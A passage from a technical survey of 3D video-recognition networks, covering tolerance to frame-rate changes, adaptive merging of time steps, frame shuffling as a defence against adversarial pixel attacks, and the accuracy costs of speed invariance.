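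For a frame count absent from training, the network uses the sub-network with the nearest count. In Zhang and colleagues' tests from 2 to 20 frames, the version trained on 4, 8 and 16 frames beat separately trained networks at every count tested. However, a version trained only on 4 and 16 frames scored 37.93% at 8, barely above the 37.36% of an ordinary network trained on 16. Adding 8-frame clips to its training raised that to 48.20%. Tolerance at two frame rates therefore does not guarantee tolerance at the rates between them.

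Running the finished network takes less than 1% more computation than running the original. Training needs more memory, and the network has to process 28 frames per video instead of 16. Still, this method avoids storing three complete networks.

This method helps only when a change in frame spacing also changes the number of input frames. If a camera sends 4 usable frames instead of 16, the software can pick the right sub-network. But if someone speeds up a video and the software still takes 16 neighbouring frames, it picks the 16-frame sub-network even though objects now move further between frames.

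### Merging similar moments

The frame spacing a network needs also depends on the video, since a weather forecast changes much less between frames than an ice-hockey game. *3D CNNs with Adaptive Temporal Feature Resolutions* uses a module early in the network to merge similar time steps, so later layers process fewer steps.

For each time step t, the module computes a low-dimensional vector z_t and its norm, Δ_t = ‖z_t‖. It divides the range from zero to the largest Δ into equal bins, merges the steps that fall in the same bin and drops the empty bins. For example, if four steps have norms of 2.9, 3.1, 5.2 and 8, and there are four bins, each bin is 2 units wide. The first two steps share a bin, so the later layers process three steps instead of four.

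The bins depend on length, so by the paper's formulas, two moments far apart in the clip can merge if their lengths are similar, and the merged steps come out in order of length. A network could learn to give successive moments increasing lengths, which would preserve their order, but the formulas don't require this.

*3D CNNs with Adaptive Temporal Feature Resolutions* reports that the module reduces computation by 33% to 53% with little change in accuracy. On Kinetics-400, a small X3D network needed 47% less computation, and its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.5%. On Something-Something v2, SlowFast needed about a third less computation and stayed within 0.1 points of its original accuracy.

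The paper's stride tests, which covered only strides of 1 and 2, gave no good evidence that the module makes a network more tolerant of frame-rate changes. Testing a network with a different number of bins than it was trained with can also lower its score. A 3D ResNet trained with 32 bins scored 69.6%, but only 51.1% when tested with 4. Training it with 4 bins instead gave 61.4%.

### Shuffling as a defence against pixel attacks

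Tolerance of disordered frames can also help against pixel attacks. Hwang and colleagues attacked four 3D networks by changing pixels by at most 4 brightness levels out of 255, which cut the networks' accuracy to between 0.3% and 8.3%. When they then shuffled the frames of the attacked videos, I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN recovered to over 50% accuracy, no matter how far the shuffle could move each frame. X3D did not recover as much.

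The full defence moves short blocks of frames instead of single frames. To fill the next position in the new clip, it picks a random starting point in the attacked clip, up to h₁ frames before or after that position but never the position itself. It copies h₂ successive frames from there, then repeats the process for the next unfilled position. For example, with h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 3, frames 10 to 12 can fill positions 14 to 16. Some frames may appear twice and others not at all. The defence runs the recogniser on ten such versions of the clip and combines the results.

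The defence works because many pixel attacks rely on a particular change appearing at a particular point in the clip. For I3D, the best settings were h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 4, which keep short stretches of movement intact. X3D worked best when single frames could move anywhere in the clip.

Hwang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the shuffling. This attacker uses expectation over transformation, a search for one pixel change P that raises the network's error on average over many random shuffles σ:

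$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[L\big(f(\sigma(X+P)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The table shows accuracy with the defence in place.

| Network | Clean videos | Ordinary attack | Attack that anticipates shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 74.3% |
| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 52.2% |

On all four networks, the attack that anticipates shuffling did less damage than the ordinary one. An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so extra knowledge should never make the attacker weaker. Hwang and colleagues suggest there are too many possible frame orders for the search to cover. That may be right, but then the search probably missed stronger attacks, so 97.6% is not a reliable measure of I3D's protection.

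One candidate for a stronger attack is to add the same pattern p to every frame. Shuffling rearranges the video but leaves this pattern exactly as it was:

$$\sigma(X + P) = \sigma(X) + P \quad \text{if } P = (p, p, \ldots, p)$$

Without the defence, such static patterns cut accuracy to between 8.3% and 27.5%. Hwang and colleagues did not report testing the defence against them. Shuffling might weaken a pattern designed for the original order, but I3D classified 97.7% of the clean videos correctly after shuffling, so the rearranged clips evidently remain similar enough for it to recognise.

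The defence also lowers accuracy on clean videos. All four networks had classified these 1,900 Kinetics videos correctly before shuffling, but with shuffling ir-CSN's accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Running ten versions of each clip takes about ten times as much computation. The settings came from tests with the ordinary attack, so the results for that attack are probably somewhat too favourable.

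Shuffling might also make it harder to plan an attack that deletes particular frames, because the attacker could not predict where the remaining frames would end up. But it cannot recover the deleted frames or restore a sped-up video's original speed.

### Pixel changes that survive averaging and dropped frames

A related problem arises when a video's owner adds small pixel changes to protect the person shown. The changes make a video generator produce a poor likeness of that person, but someone who wants to use the video can try to remove them. Huang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Delving into the Temporal Challenges of Unified Video Protection*, studied how well such changes survive edits to the frames. Their changes targeted the generator's encoder, a 3D network that condenses groups of frames.

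One study compared changes fitted separately to each video with a nine-frame pattern that repeats throughout all videos of a person. Each frame of the pattern is the average of its earlier frames plus a part of its own, so neighbouring frames are similar. The researchers also trained the pattern to remain effective after neighbouring frames are averaged. They filtered the protected videos over time, fine-tuned a generator on them, and measured how closely its faces matched the real person. A lower score means better protection, and unprotected videos gave 0.623.

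| Filter over time | Changes fitted to one video | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Average of five frames | 0.463 | 0.136 |
| Gaussian average | 0.469 | 0.111 |
| Low-pass filter | 0.503 | 0.097 |

The changes fitted to one video gave almost perfect protection, but filtering the video removed most of it. The repeating pattern gave weaker protection before filtering but survived all three filters.

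In a separate test, Huang and colleagues dropped 30% of the frames at random and filled each gap with a copy of the nearest remaining frame. Changes computed independently for each frame lost almost all their effect on the encoder, even though copying frames does not blend any pixels. Patterns that were more consistent over time kept more of their effect. The test measured only the encoder's output, not the generated videos.

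These results concern generators, but they support the same doubt about whether shuffling frames protects recognisers. Averaging, dropping or shuffling frames can disrupt pixel changes that vary from frame to frame, but an attacker who expects this can use a steadier pattern. Averaging also blurs real motion, which may make a 3D recogniser less accurate even without an attack.

### What tolerance costs

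Training a network to ignore speed can remove evidence it needs. Suppose walkers complete one leg cycle per second, runners complete 1.5, and a network can tell them apart only by this rate. At normal playback speed, the network can separate them perfectly.

Now resample every training video by a random factor between 0.2 and 3.0 and keep its label. The walkers' cycle rates spread evenly over 0.2 to 3.0 per second, and the runners' over 0.3 to 4.5. With equal numbers of both, the probability that someone with 1.5 cycles per second is a walker is

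$$\frac{1/2.8}{1/2.8 + 1/4.2} = 0.6$$

where 2.8 and 4.2 are the widths of the two ranges. The best guess for a runner at normal speed is now "walking". The network has learned the right answer for its training data, which contain more sped-up walkers than runners at that rate.

Speed is not the only clue to running, because real runners also differ from walkers in posture, clothing and surroundings. In the tests by Ganesh and colleagues on HMDB51, the ordinary TSN, which processes frames separately, averaged 57.3% accuracy on "run" across test speeds, while I3D averaged 16.0%. On "walk", TSN averaged 25.8% and I3D 44.2%. Ganesh and colleagues did not publish the accuracy of the T-RECS networks on these two classes, so the size of this trade-off in practice is unknown.

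A network can tolerate a known change in frame rate without losing information about speed. Zhang and colleagues assume that taking fewer frames does not change a video's class. This is safe because the person in the video still moves at the same speed. With 4 frames instead of 16, each gap is four times as long, and a sub-network trained on 4 frames can learn what walking and running look like at that spacing. Reading frames by their correct timestamps also preserves the difference between walking and running. A network loses the speed information when it has to give the same label at every playback speed without being given that speed.

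Tolerance of shuffling has a similar drawback when frame order defines the class, as with pushing and pulling in Something-Something. Hwang and colleagues tested their defence only on Kinetics. Schiappa and colleagues found that shuffling reduced I3D's accuracy far more on Something-Something than on Kinetics, so the defence would probably also reduce accuracy on clean videos much more on Something-Something.

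Training on a narrower range of speeds limits the loss. If two actions differ only in their cycle rates, r₁ for the slower and r₂ for the faster, their resampled ranges stay separate as long as

$$\frac{\alpha_{\max}}{\alpha_{\min}} < \frac{r_2}{r_1}$$

For the walkers and runners above, the right-hand side is 1.5. Training with factors from 0.9 to 1.1 gives a ratio of about 1.2, which keeps the two actions separate, while the T-RECS range of 0.2 to 3.0 gives a ratio of 15. However, the narrower range would not prepare the network for a video at double speed.
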